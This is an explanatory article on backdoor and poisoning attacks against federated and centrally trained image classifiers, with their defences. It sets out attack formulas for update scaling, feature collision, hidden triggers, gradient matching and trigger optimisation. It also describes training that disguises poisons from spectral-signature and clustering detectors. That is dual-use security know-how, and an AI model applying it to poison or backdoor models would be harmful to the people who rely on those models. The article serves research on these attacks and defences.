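# Feature-space backdoor attacks in federated learning and how they differ from pixel-pattern triggers

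## Federated learning, backdoors and the two kinds of trigger

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. Because the server never sees the records, a dishonest client can train its copy on doctored examples and plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the shared model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain signal, the trigger, appears in the input. In the earliest attacks, the trigger was a pattern of pixels that the attacker drew beforehand, such as a white square in a corner of the picture. Later attackers compute the trigger or the poisoned model by optimisation. They aim, openly or implicitly, to make the numbers the model computes internally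 for a triggered picture resemble those for ordinary pictures of the class the attacker wants. Researchers often call these newer methods feature-space attacks, and their designers present them as harder to detect.

### One round of training

The name and the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes a few passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at new weights $w^k_{t+1}$. It returns its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then averages the clients' weights in proportion to the size of their datasets, where $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them:

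$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Many security studies give all $K$ clients equal weight instead, because a client could otherwise gain influence by lying about how much data it has. Both Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, and Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, give this reason. The rule becomes

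$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

Suppose one of ten clients is malicious and the model has nearly finished training, so the nine honest updates to one weight are small and scatter around zero. The attacker needs that weight to rise by 1.0 and sends an update of 1.0, but averaging the ten updates raises it by only about 0.1. If the next round draws ten honest clients, their training pulls the weight back towards values that suit their own data, and the 0.1 increase tends to wear away.

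Honest clients' updates also differ from one another, because their data are usually non-IID. McMahan and colleagues use this to mean that no single user's data represent the whole population. Clients may differ in their mix of classes or the style of their inputs. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) adds that they may also differ in how much data they have. Simulations usually imitate this variation by drawing each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α makes the shares more uneven as it shrinks. The variation makes an attacker somewhat harder to detect, since an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

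### Fixed pixel patterns

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed the pixel-pattern backdoor for a setting without federated learning, in which a customer pays a dishonest outside firm to train a network. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every unmodified image. They added stamped copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set with the labels they wanted, then retrained the network. They tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. In the worst case, the network failed to give the planted answer for 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tested it on clean data would not notice the backdoor. On road signs, a small yellow square, a picture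 of a bomb and a picture of a flower each made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Anyone who looked through that training set could find a 7 labeled 3. This kind of mislabeling is called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a label that looks correct, which makes the poisoning much harder to spot when someone can inspect the data. In a federation, only the client sees its own data, so, as Nguyen and colleagues note, federated attackers don't need to keep their labels clean.

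Averaging the clients' updates makes it hard for an attacker to backdoor a federated model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that poisoning a client's data with a pixel pattern failed outright when used alone. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tried to make the shared model classify triggered pictures as birds. It classified 10% of them as birds, which is the proportion of birds in the dataset.

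Their remedy was to enlarge the update before sending it. In their version of the averaging rule the server adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is now the number of all participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Near the end of training the honest updates roughly cancel. An attacker who wants the shared model to become the backdoored model $X$ can therefore solve for the weights to submit:

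$$\tilde{w} = w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

With 100 participants and $\eta = 1$, the scaling factor was 100. In the ten-client example above, it would be 10 because the server divides by ten. One such submission in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without harming the model's ordinary performance. The backdoor then faded gradually. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly studied semantic backdoors, where the trigger is something already in the scene, such as green paint on a car, and nobody edits the picture, but the scaling also worked for the pixel pattern.

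An update scaled up a hundredfold is also conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues had malicious clients send scaled updates in a single round to implant a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of triggered images under plain averaging and on 0.0% when the server capped the length of every update, a defence called norm clipping. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated defences of this kind and proposed a variant of the attack whose training loss penalises updates that look abnormal.

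In *DBA* ("distributed backdoor attack"), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a fixed pattern into four pieces and gave one piece to each malicious client. The shared model responded to the whole pattern even though no client had trained on it. On MNIST, 50 rounds after a one-off attack with scaled updates, the whole pattern still worked on 89% of images, compared with 21% when a single attacker had planted it.

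Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that that comparison changes both the trigger, from whole to pieces, and the number of attackers, from one to four. They also tested four attackers who all use the complete pattern. On CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack, the success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than a lone attacker's when the four clients used pieces, and 22.8 points higher when all four used the complete pattern. Most of the advantage therefore comes from sending more poisoned updates, though splitting helped when the pieces sat far apart, in the corners of the image. Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on pieces usually responds to one piece alone, at a median of 86% of its success on the full pattern, so a defence that removes only the full pattern could leave working triggers behind. The attack is also fragile when the server draws the malicious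 clients at random, instead of their all being forced into the same rounds. In that setting, Dao and colleagues found that the split pattern succeeded on 37.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 58.2% for an undivided one.

### What a feature vector is

The digit classifier in Gu and colleagues' experiment takes an image as 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values. Two convolutional layers slide small filters over the image to detect strokes and edges, and another layer condenses the result into 512 numbers. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of these numbers, one for each digit, and converts the sums into probabilities. The list of 512 numbers is the feature vector of the image $x$, written $\phi(x)$, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Since the last layer receives only the feature vector, two images with nearly the same feature vector get nearly the same probabilities, however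 different they look to a person.

A backdoored network can misclassify triggered images in two ways. It can put them in their own region of feature space and attach the target label to that region, or it can put them among the genuine members of the target class. The road-sign networks seem to have done the first, since Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. According to *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), training a model directly to link trigger and label generally has this effect, and existing defences depend on the differences it leaves between malicious and honest models. Much of the case for the stealth of newer attacks depends on whether they really put triggered images among the genuine members of the target class.

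### Patch or whole image, fixed or optimised

Where a trigger lies in an image and how the attacker chose its values are separate properties. Describing the old attacks as visible patches and the new ones as faint noise over the whole image conflates the two. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts triggers by form, separating patches from patterns blended into the picture. Nguyen and colleagues instead distinguish triggers that an attacker makes without reference to the model from triggers that depend on it.

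Both fixed and optimised triggers can be either a small patch or a change to the whole image. BadNets uses a fixed patch of corner pixels, while a faint pattern chosen in advance and blended over the entire picture is also fixed. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network, called a generator, to alter each benign image, so its trigger is optimised and has no set patch. An optimised trigger can also be a patch. Dao and colleagues ran *A3FL* (2023), a federated attack that optimises its trigger, with a square of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, the same size as the fixed pattern used alongside it. Here, a pixel-pattern trigger means one whose values the attacker fixed without using the model, whatever its size or visibility.

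### Three attacks under one name

"Feature-space attack" is also a loose term. It covers three procedures, which differ in what the attacker adjusts and what the loss measures.

In a feature collision the attacker adjusts a training image. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The attacker picks a victim image $x_v$, say an aeroplane that the finished model should mistake for a frog, and a base image $x_b$, an ordinary frog, and looks for

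$$\min_x \;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_v)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The left-hand term moves the poison's feature vector towards the aeroplane's. The other term keeps the poison's pixels close to the frog's, so that the label "frog" still looks right, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A model trained on this poison has to classify that point in feature space as "frog". *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes how the class boundary shifts to include the poisons, which puts the nearby aeroplane on the frog side. This basic form of the attack has no trigger and works on one chosen image. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), it is reliable when the attacker knows the network that computes $\phi$. A federated client knows the network because the server sends it. However, a clean label gives the attacker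 little advantage where nobody inspects the data.

In trigger optimisation, the method of A3FL, the attacker adjusts the trigger $\delta$:

$$\min_\delta \;\sum_x \ell\big(f_w(x\oplus\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $x\oplus\delta$ is an image with the trigger applied, $f_w$ is the model's prediction, $y^*$ is the target class, and the loss $\ell$ falls as the prediction approaches $y^*$. The formula does not include the feature vector $\phi$, so it shapes the features only indirectly. Because the last layer's only input is $\phi$, the trigger can raise the target class's score only by moving $\phi$ to a point that scores well. That point need not lie among real members of the class. Dao and colleagues suggest that optimised triggers succeed because they align with natural features of the target class, which is plausible, but the objective does not guarantee this alignment.

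In feature alignment, finally, the attacker adjusts the model. The malicious client trains its weights $w$ to shrink the distance between the features of triggered images and those of genuine target-class images $x'$:

$$\min_w \; d\big(\phi_w(x\oplus\delta),\,\phi_w(x')\big)$$

SPA, the attack proposed by Zhu and colleagues, aligns features while training to preserve the model's normal behaviour. They contrast it with A3FL and similar attacks, which they say still tie the trigger to a label through an ordinary supervised loss. An attack can also combine feature alignment with trigger optimisation, as SPA does.

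### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A backdoor that lowers it noticeably gives itself away. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian and colleagues count only inputs from other classes:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_w(x\oplus\delta)=y^* \;\big|\; y\neq y^*\big]$$

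where $y$ is the true class. The restriction matters. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey omits it, and on a test set with ten equal classes a perfectly healthy model would then score 10%, just as the failed pixel-pattern attack did with its birds.

A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds that ASR stays above a threshold after the attack stops. Dao and colleagues set the threshold at 50% and train for 300 rounds after the attack, so a recorded lifespan of 299 means only that the backdoor outlasted the experiment. A high ASR while malicious clients are still sending updates is not evidence that the backdoor will persist. Of the 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no attack-free period.

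Some defences try to detect and discard malicious updates, which only works if the server can inspect updates individually. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. If 100 of 1,000 updates are malicious and a detector flags 200, including 80 of the malicious ones, its recall is 80%, its precision is 40%, and the server discards 120 honest updates. Comparing papers requires checking how each one defines these measures, because Nguyen and colleagues use "true positive rate", usually another name for recall, for a quantity whose formula is that of precision.

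## Experiments on pooled data: poisons built to match features

Researchers first learned to hide poisons in feature space outside federated learning. In their experiments, a victim gathers all the training data in one place and trains one model on it, unaware that an attacker has added some altered examples. The victim can inspect the data, so these attackers put much of their effort into making the poisons look harmless.

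### Feature collision

In a feature collision, the attacker alters a base image to minimise the squared distance between its features and those of a victim image, plus $\beta$ times the squared change in its pixels.

A two-pixel picture shows how an image can be close to the base image in pixels and to the victim image in features. Suppose the network computes a single feature, $\phi(x)=10(x_1-x_2)$. The base image (0.50, 0.50) has feature 0 and the victim image (0.90, 0.80) has feature 1. Moving the base image to (0.55, 0.45) raises its feature to 1, although each pixel moves by only 0.05 and the picture is still far from the victim in brightness. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the minimum lies almost exactly there. At $\beta=200$ the minimum is halfway, at (0.525, 0.475), with a feature of 0.5. Small pixel changes are enough to match the victim's feature because the network multiplies the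 difference between the pixels by ten. Real images have thousands of pixels, and small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in $\phi$.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack under favorable conditions. They took InceptionV3, an image network already trained on a large dataset, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 pictures plus one poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different victim image, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. On average, the poison rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees and lowered accuracy on other pictures by 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting perfect success elsewhere, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training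 examples (1,801) and so could fit every example, including the poison.

The attack became much harder when all the layers were trained. On CIFAR-10, with a small pretrained network, a single poison failed and the class boundary hardly moved. Training instead changed the early layers until the poisoned frog again had the features of an ordinary frog, while the victim aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes. The attack exploited a flaw in the network's features, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired that flaw.

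Shafahi and colleagues got round this by making 50 poisons from different base images and blending a faint copy of the victim image into each. About 60% of attacks then made the network classify a bird as a dog. When the classes were aeroplanes and frogs, 53% of attacks succeeded on randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% on those the network had classified with the least confidence. The drawback of blending is that it puts some of the victim's actual pixels in the training data.

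### A backdoor whose patch never appears in training

A collision affects one chosen image. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extended the idea to a backdoor that works on new pictures. The attacker pastes a patch $\delta$ onto a picture $x_s$ from the source class, the class to be misread, and then alters an ordinary picture $x_t$ of the target class until its features match:

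$$\min_z\;\|\phi(z)-\phi(x_s\oplus\delta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_t\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

The constraint keeps every pixel of the poison $z$ less than $\epsilon$ away from $x_t$, where $\epsilon$ is usually 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The victim receives only $z$, which looks like a member of the target class and has the right label. The patch stays secret until the attacker uses it on the trained model. Saha and colleagues varied the source pictures and the patch's position during the optimisation so that the poisons would spread over the whole region of feature space where patched pictures fall.

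"Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" reports an experiment in which the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, was fine-tuned to separate two ImageNet classes. The training data included 100 poisons alongside 800 clean pictures of the target class, and the patch covered less than 2% of a picture. Over ten random pairs of classes, accuracy on patched source pictures fell from 98.7% with a clean model to 43.7% with a poisoned one, which assigned the other 56.3% to the target class. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean pictures was 98.2%. Poisoning in the style of BadNets, with visible patches and false labels, was only slightly more effective, lowering accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4% with the same number of poisons.

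The attack weakened as the task became more realistic. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 36%. When Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer and retrained the three layers above it, accuracy on patched pictures was 64.6%, up from 50.4% when they retrained only the last layer.

### How much depended on the set-up

These results came from different networks, datasets and limits on the size of the changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on the attacks. Tom Goldstein, one of the benchmark's five designers, had also worked on *Poison Frogs!*, one of the attacks they tested.

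When they recreated the original conditions as closely as they could, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the hidden trigger in 69%. Then they changed one thing at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step in training image models, reduced collision's success rate to 51%. Replacing the AlexNet variant with ResNet-18, a more modern network, reduced the hidden trigger's success rate to 18%. When the victim image was mirrored after training, collision succeeded in 7% of trials. Some supposedly clean poisons were also visibly damaged, including an image of a cat that a person could no longer recognise.

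For the standard benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 levels out of 255 and chose the classes and images at random. When the victim used a frozen network that the attacker knew, feature collision succeeded in 22% of CIFAR-10 trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 10%. When the attacker didn't know the frozen network, the rates were 7% and 9.5%. When the victim trained a network from scratch, the rates fell to 1.33% and 2.67%, even though the attacker could poison 500 images.

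Matching features can sometimes work against a network trained from scratch. *Bullseye Polytope*, which builds on the method in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the victim's features with those of several poisons. Its success rate was only 2.33% on CIFAR-10 but 44% on TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. The TinyImageNet figure comes from 25 trials with a single type of network, which the attacker also used to make the poisons.

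### Matching gradients instead of features

The strongest from-scratch attack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, *Witches' Brew*, succeeded in 26% of trials and didn't compare features at all. It works on gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, applied the same principle to a backdoor with a hidden patch. Their attacker minimises

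$$1-\frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{backdoor}}}{\|g_{\text{poison}}\|\,\|g_{\text{backdoor}}\|}$$

Here $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the average gradient of the ordinary training loss on the poisons with their correct labels, and $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the gradient of a loss that falls as the model assigns patched source pictures to the target class. The expression is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. If it is small, every step the victim takes to fit the innocent-looking poisons also moves the model towards the backdoor.

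This objective does not include the feature vector, so the attack does not require the victim's features to stay the same as when the attacker computed them. The gradients still depend on the model's weights, however, and the attacker has to compute those gradients on a stand-in model. Souri and colleagues retrained the stand-in on the poisons several times while making them, so that it would behave more like the victim's model. They also chose images with large gradients to carry the poison. These two additions raised the attack's success rate on patched CIFAR-10 images from 34% to 85%, with 1% of the training set poisoned and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

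Under the same conditions, the hidden trigger attack of Saha and colleagues had an average success rate of 4.09% across three kinds of network, compared with 80.47% for Sleeper Agent. The limit on pixel changes was 16 levels, twice that of the benchmark. With a limit of 8 levels, Sleeper Agent's success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 37%. Its success rate also fell, to about 30%, when the attacker prepared the poisons on ResNet-18 and the victim used a different network. Preparing them on several stand-in networks raised that rate to about 54%. Souri and colleagues add that results varied widely between pairs of classes.

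In both hidden-patch attacks, the attacker picks the patch first and then optimises the training images. Saha and colleagues used a random grid of colours as their patch. The trigger is therefore an ordinary pixel pattern, and the optimisation hides it from the victim during training.

### Detectors that look for a separate group

A person may miss such poisons, but a victim who holds the data can also examine their features. Two detectors from 2018 rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinguishable groups in feature space.

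Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a model on the suspect data and collect the feature vectors of all examples with a given label. They subtract the average vector $\hat\mu$ and use singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

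The victim deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. To decide how many to delete, the victim has to guess the largest plausible number of poisons and multiply it by 1.5.

It works if the poisons lie far enough from the clean examples to determine $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the groups, apart from a small fraction of each, when their means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

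$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition requires the means to be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and farther apart, about 11$\sigma$, if only 5% is. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

They had reason to expect a wide gap, because a trigger predicts its label perfectly and training tends to amplify whatever signal it produces in the features. The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing useful. On CIFAR-10 they used triggers made of a single pixel or a small X or L, and added up to 500 mislabeled pictures to a class of 5,000. In their main results with 500 poisons, the filter left at most 7 behind. With 250 it once left 57, when the model had learned the backdoor only partly and the trigger worked 74% of the time. Even then, retraining on the filtered data reduced the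 attack's success to 2%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that another method, which clusters features, separates poisons poorly when the trigger is one pixel on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) deals with the filter's use on models of program code.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that compresses the feature vectors of each class to about ten numbers and splits them into two clusters. The method produces two clusters even when no data is poisoned, so the victim needs a further test. The most reliable test in the paper's experiments was to train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify the omitted examples. If the model assigns most of them to another class, the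 cluster is probably poison. On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned by a fixed pattern in the corner, the clusters matched the true division into poisoned and clean for 99.97% of examples, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels.

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defence, because an attacker who supplies only data would have to make poisons that resemble the target class in feature space whatever network and training settings the victim chose. That argument depends on the attacker having no control over training.

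The hidden-patch attacks were already hard for these detectors to catch. Saha and colleagues ran the spectral filter on the class known to contain their 100 poisons and removed 135 of its 900 images. The filter caught no poisons in eight of the ten class pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Random removal would have caught about 15 in each. They attribute the failure to the small gap between poisons and clean target images. Their frozen network may also have contributed, because its features could not adapt to amplify the trigger the way features did in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

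The detectors did better against Sleeper Agent. The spectral filter cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 37%, and activation clustering cut it to 15% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 72%.

Comparing labels with features can also expose collision poisons. A poisoned frog image looks correctly labelled to people, but if it has the features of an aeroplane, its neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes, at least until the network retrains. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* uses this by checking whether an example's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours.

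### Attacks built to defeat the detectors

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training. The trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the poisoned examples had false labels. Alongside the classifier they trained a discriminator, a small second network that receives a feature vector and guesses whether it came from a triggered picture. The classifier's weights $w$ minimise

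$$\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\ell_D\big(D(\phi_w(x)),B(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's guess, $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered pictures and 0 for clean ones, and $\ell_D$ is the discriminator's error. The minus sign rewards the classifier for features that make the discriminator fail. The two networks train against each other until triggered and clean pictures have similar features, while the classifier still has to get its labels right, including the false ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the disguise counts.

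The experiments tested two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The spectral filter left between 0.6% and 2.4% of the poisons in the data under ordinary poisoning, but between 46.9% and 68.5% when the model was disguised. On CIFAR-10 the filter deleted 46.5% of the target class, so random deletion would have left about 53.5% of the poisons. On traffic signs the filter did worse than random deletion. After retraining on the filtered data, the trigger worked 90% to 97% of the time if the original model was disguised, compared with at most 1.5% if it was not.

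Tan and Shokri evaluated activation clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters separate poison from clean data perfectly and about 0 when they do no better than chance. The index fell from at least 0.979 to between 0.0006 and 0.642. The backdoor then survived filtering and retraining with a success rate of at least 74%, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would discard whichever of the two clusters was better to remove.

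This attacker had more power than the one Chen and colleagues assumed. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) returned to an attacker who can only add data and whose victim trains from scratch. In ordinary poisoning, every picture with the trigger has the target label, so the model can learn to respond to the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues also put the trigger on additional pictures that kept their correct labels. To fit all the examples, the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, which brings the features of poisoned and clean pictures closer together.

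The correctly labeled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, Qi and colleagues used faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger when attacking the trained model. In Adap-Blend, the trigger is a pattern blended over the whole picture, and each poison contains a random half of its pieces. In Adap-Patch, each poison contains one of four faint patches, and the attacker later applies two of them at full strength. On CIFAR-10, they used 150 poisons with the target label and added 150 correctly labeled pictures for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. Without a defence, Adap-Patch succeeded on 97.5% of pictures and Adap-Blend on 76.5%.

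The table shows the share of poisons that each detector removed. SPECTRE, a later detector based on the same assumption, was the strongest that Qi and colleagues tried.

| Experiment | Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack built to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri, white square | Spectral signatures | 97.6–99.4% | 31.5–53.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, patches | Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% |
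| | Activation clustering | 100% | 0% |
| | SPECTRE | 100% | 0% |
| Qi and colleagues, blended pattern | Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| | Activation clustering | 0% | 0% |
| | SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% |

Activation clustering also missed the ordinary blended pattern completely, so its failure against Adap-Blend isn't evidence that the new design hides better. SPECTRE is a fairer test. Without the extra pictures, it removed 67.3% of the Adap-Blend poisons, even though the triggers were still faint and partial, so the pictures made most of the difference. The disguise became noticeably weaker when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 1,000. A simple linear classifier trained with labels showing which examples were poisoned could also still find a difference between the two groups, though a much smaller one than before.

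Neither experiment needed an optimised trigger. Tan and Shokri used a white square, and Qi and colleagues used patterns they chose without using the model. Whether a backdoor forms its own group in feature space therefore depends on the training as well as the trigger. Pictures with a fixed pixel pattern can have features that mix with those of clean pictures if the attacker changes how the model learns the pattern.

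### What changes in a federation

All these experiments trained a single model on pooled data, and the most successful collisions used a network whose features stayed fixed. An attacker in federated learning knows more than one whose victim trains from scratch, because the server sends it the current weights every round and it can make new poisons to suit them. But those weights keep changing as honest clients train every layer on real images of frogs and aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison stopped matching its target's features when all the layers were retrained, and honest training might have the same effect. Neither the 100% success rate on a frozen network nor the 1.33% rate when training from scratch is a sound estimate for a federated attacker.

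With pooled data, the victim's model trains directly on the poisons, whereas in a federation they affect the shared model only through one client's update. The pooled experiments had no client updates to measure, so they can't show whether training on matched features makes an update look less unusual, or how many rounds the backdoor would last after the client stopped sending poisoned updates.

Much of the design of these attacks is meant to survive an inspection of the training data, which a federated server cannot carry out. The server cannot run spectral signatures or activation clustering either, because both need the suspect training examples and their labels. It could compute features for its own test set, but that set would contain no poisons. The fall in detection from 98% to 10% was therefore measured on a defence that the server could not have run in this form.

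Tan and Shokri's attacker most resembles a federated one, because a malicious client also controls its own training and could add the same penalty to its loss, much as SPA adds feature alignment. But the client controls only one copy of the model, and averaging with honest updates might undo the penalty's effect.

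## Federated attacks that optimise the trigger against the shared model's predictions

An attacker who poisons pooled data often has to prepare the poisons on a stand-in for the victim's model, and Sleeper Agent worked less well when the stand-in was a different kind of network. A malicious client needs no stand-in, because the server sends it the current weights $w_t$ whenever it is selected for a round. The client can use these weights to calculate how each pixel of a picture affects the score of the target class. Most federated attacks that optimise the trigger share the objective set out earlier, choosing $\delta$ to minimise $\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x\oplus\delta),\,y^*\big)$, averaged over the client's own pictures.

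The client first keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the trigger instead. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's pixels, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on new images. Then it stamps the trigger on part of its data, labels those images $y^*$, trains its copy of the model on the mixture and sends the update.

### Local and global success

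The malicious client trains its own copy of the model until the trigger works there, but the server averages that copy with the others, and the trigger has to work on the average. The attack succeeds when the margin, which is the target class's score on a triggered picture minus the highest score of any other class, is above zero. As an example, assume that margins change in proportion to the weights and that nine honest clients leave the margin where it was. With a white square as the trigger, the shared model has a margin of −5. The malicious client trains its copy to +5, so the attack works on that copy, but averaging keeps only a tenth of the ten-point gain and the new shared model has a margin of −4. If the client first optimises the trigger until the margin on the received model is −0.4, training its copy to +5 adds 5.4 points. Averaging keeps 0.54 of them, which brings the shared model's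 margin to +0.14, and the attack succeeds.

*A3FL* compared attack success rates on the malicious client's own copy of the model and on the shared model, using CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, of which five were malicious and ten took part in each round. All five attacks reached about 100% on the malicious client's copy, but only A3FL had nearly the same rate on the shared model. F3BA, an earlier attack that optimises its trigger by its effect on features, succeeded on 100% of pictures on the client's copy as soon as it started, but on fewer than 20% on the shared model for the first few rounds.

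CerP, short for Cerberus Poisoning, also lost most of its effect in averaging. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, designed it for several malicious clients that work together. In simplified notation, they solve

$$\min_{\delta,\,\{w_i\}}\;\sum_i\Big[L_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i)+L_i^{\text{trig}}(w_i,\delta)+\alpha\,\|w_i-\bar w_i\|\Big]+\beta\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(w_i,w_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta-\delta_0\|_2\le\varphi$$

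The first two terms are the losses of malicious client $i$ on clean pictures and on triggered pictures labelled $y^*$. The $\alpha$ term penalises distance from $\bar w_i$, the weights the client would have reached by honest training. The $\beta$ term penalises resemblance between the malicious clients' models, because some defences try to detect near-copies. The constraint keeps the trigger close to a starting pattern $\delta_0$. In each round, the attackers first tune the trigger on the model they have just received and then train their copies of it.

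Lyu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for tuning the trigger. Their argument uses $\epsilon$, the size of the further change a triggered image would need before a cleanly trained model gave the same output as the poisoned one. For a fully connected network, they derive lower and upper bounds on the distance between the poisoned weights and the shared model's, and both bounds increase with $\epsilon$. Tuning the trigger reduces $\epsilon$ and so lowers both bounds. If $\epsilon$ were zero, the trigger would already work on the clean model and the attacker would not need to poison it, but they thought this hard to achieve in practice.

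The ablation by Lyu and colleagues supports the argument much more strongly on LOAN than on Fashion-MNIST. LOAN is a set of lending records, and the trigger changes some of the entries. The untuned starting trigger failed completely under eight of eleven defences, while the tuned one succeeded more than 99.9% of the time under all of them. Dropping the distance penalty made no difference on this dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the untuned trigger still worked at least 64% of the time under every defence. The distance penalty mattered under Krum, a defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attack succeeded 62% of the time without the distance penalty, compared with 95% when they dropped only the similarity penalty.

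The gap *A3FL* reports for CerP depends partly on the number of attackers. Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four malicious clients among the 20 in each round, and CerP then succeeded on more than 80% of CIFAR-100 images under every defence they tried. The first comparison in *A3FL* gave CerP one malicious client among 100, which the server would select about once in ten rounds. CerP therefore does badly with few attackers, but this doesn't show that optimised triggers generally fail to survive averaging.

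### Preparing for a model that changes

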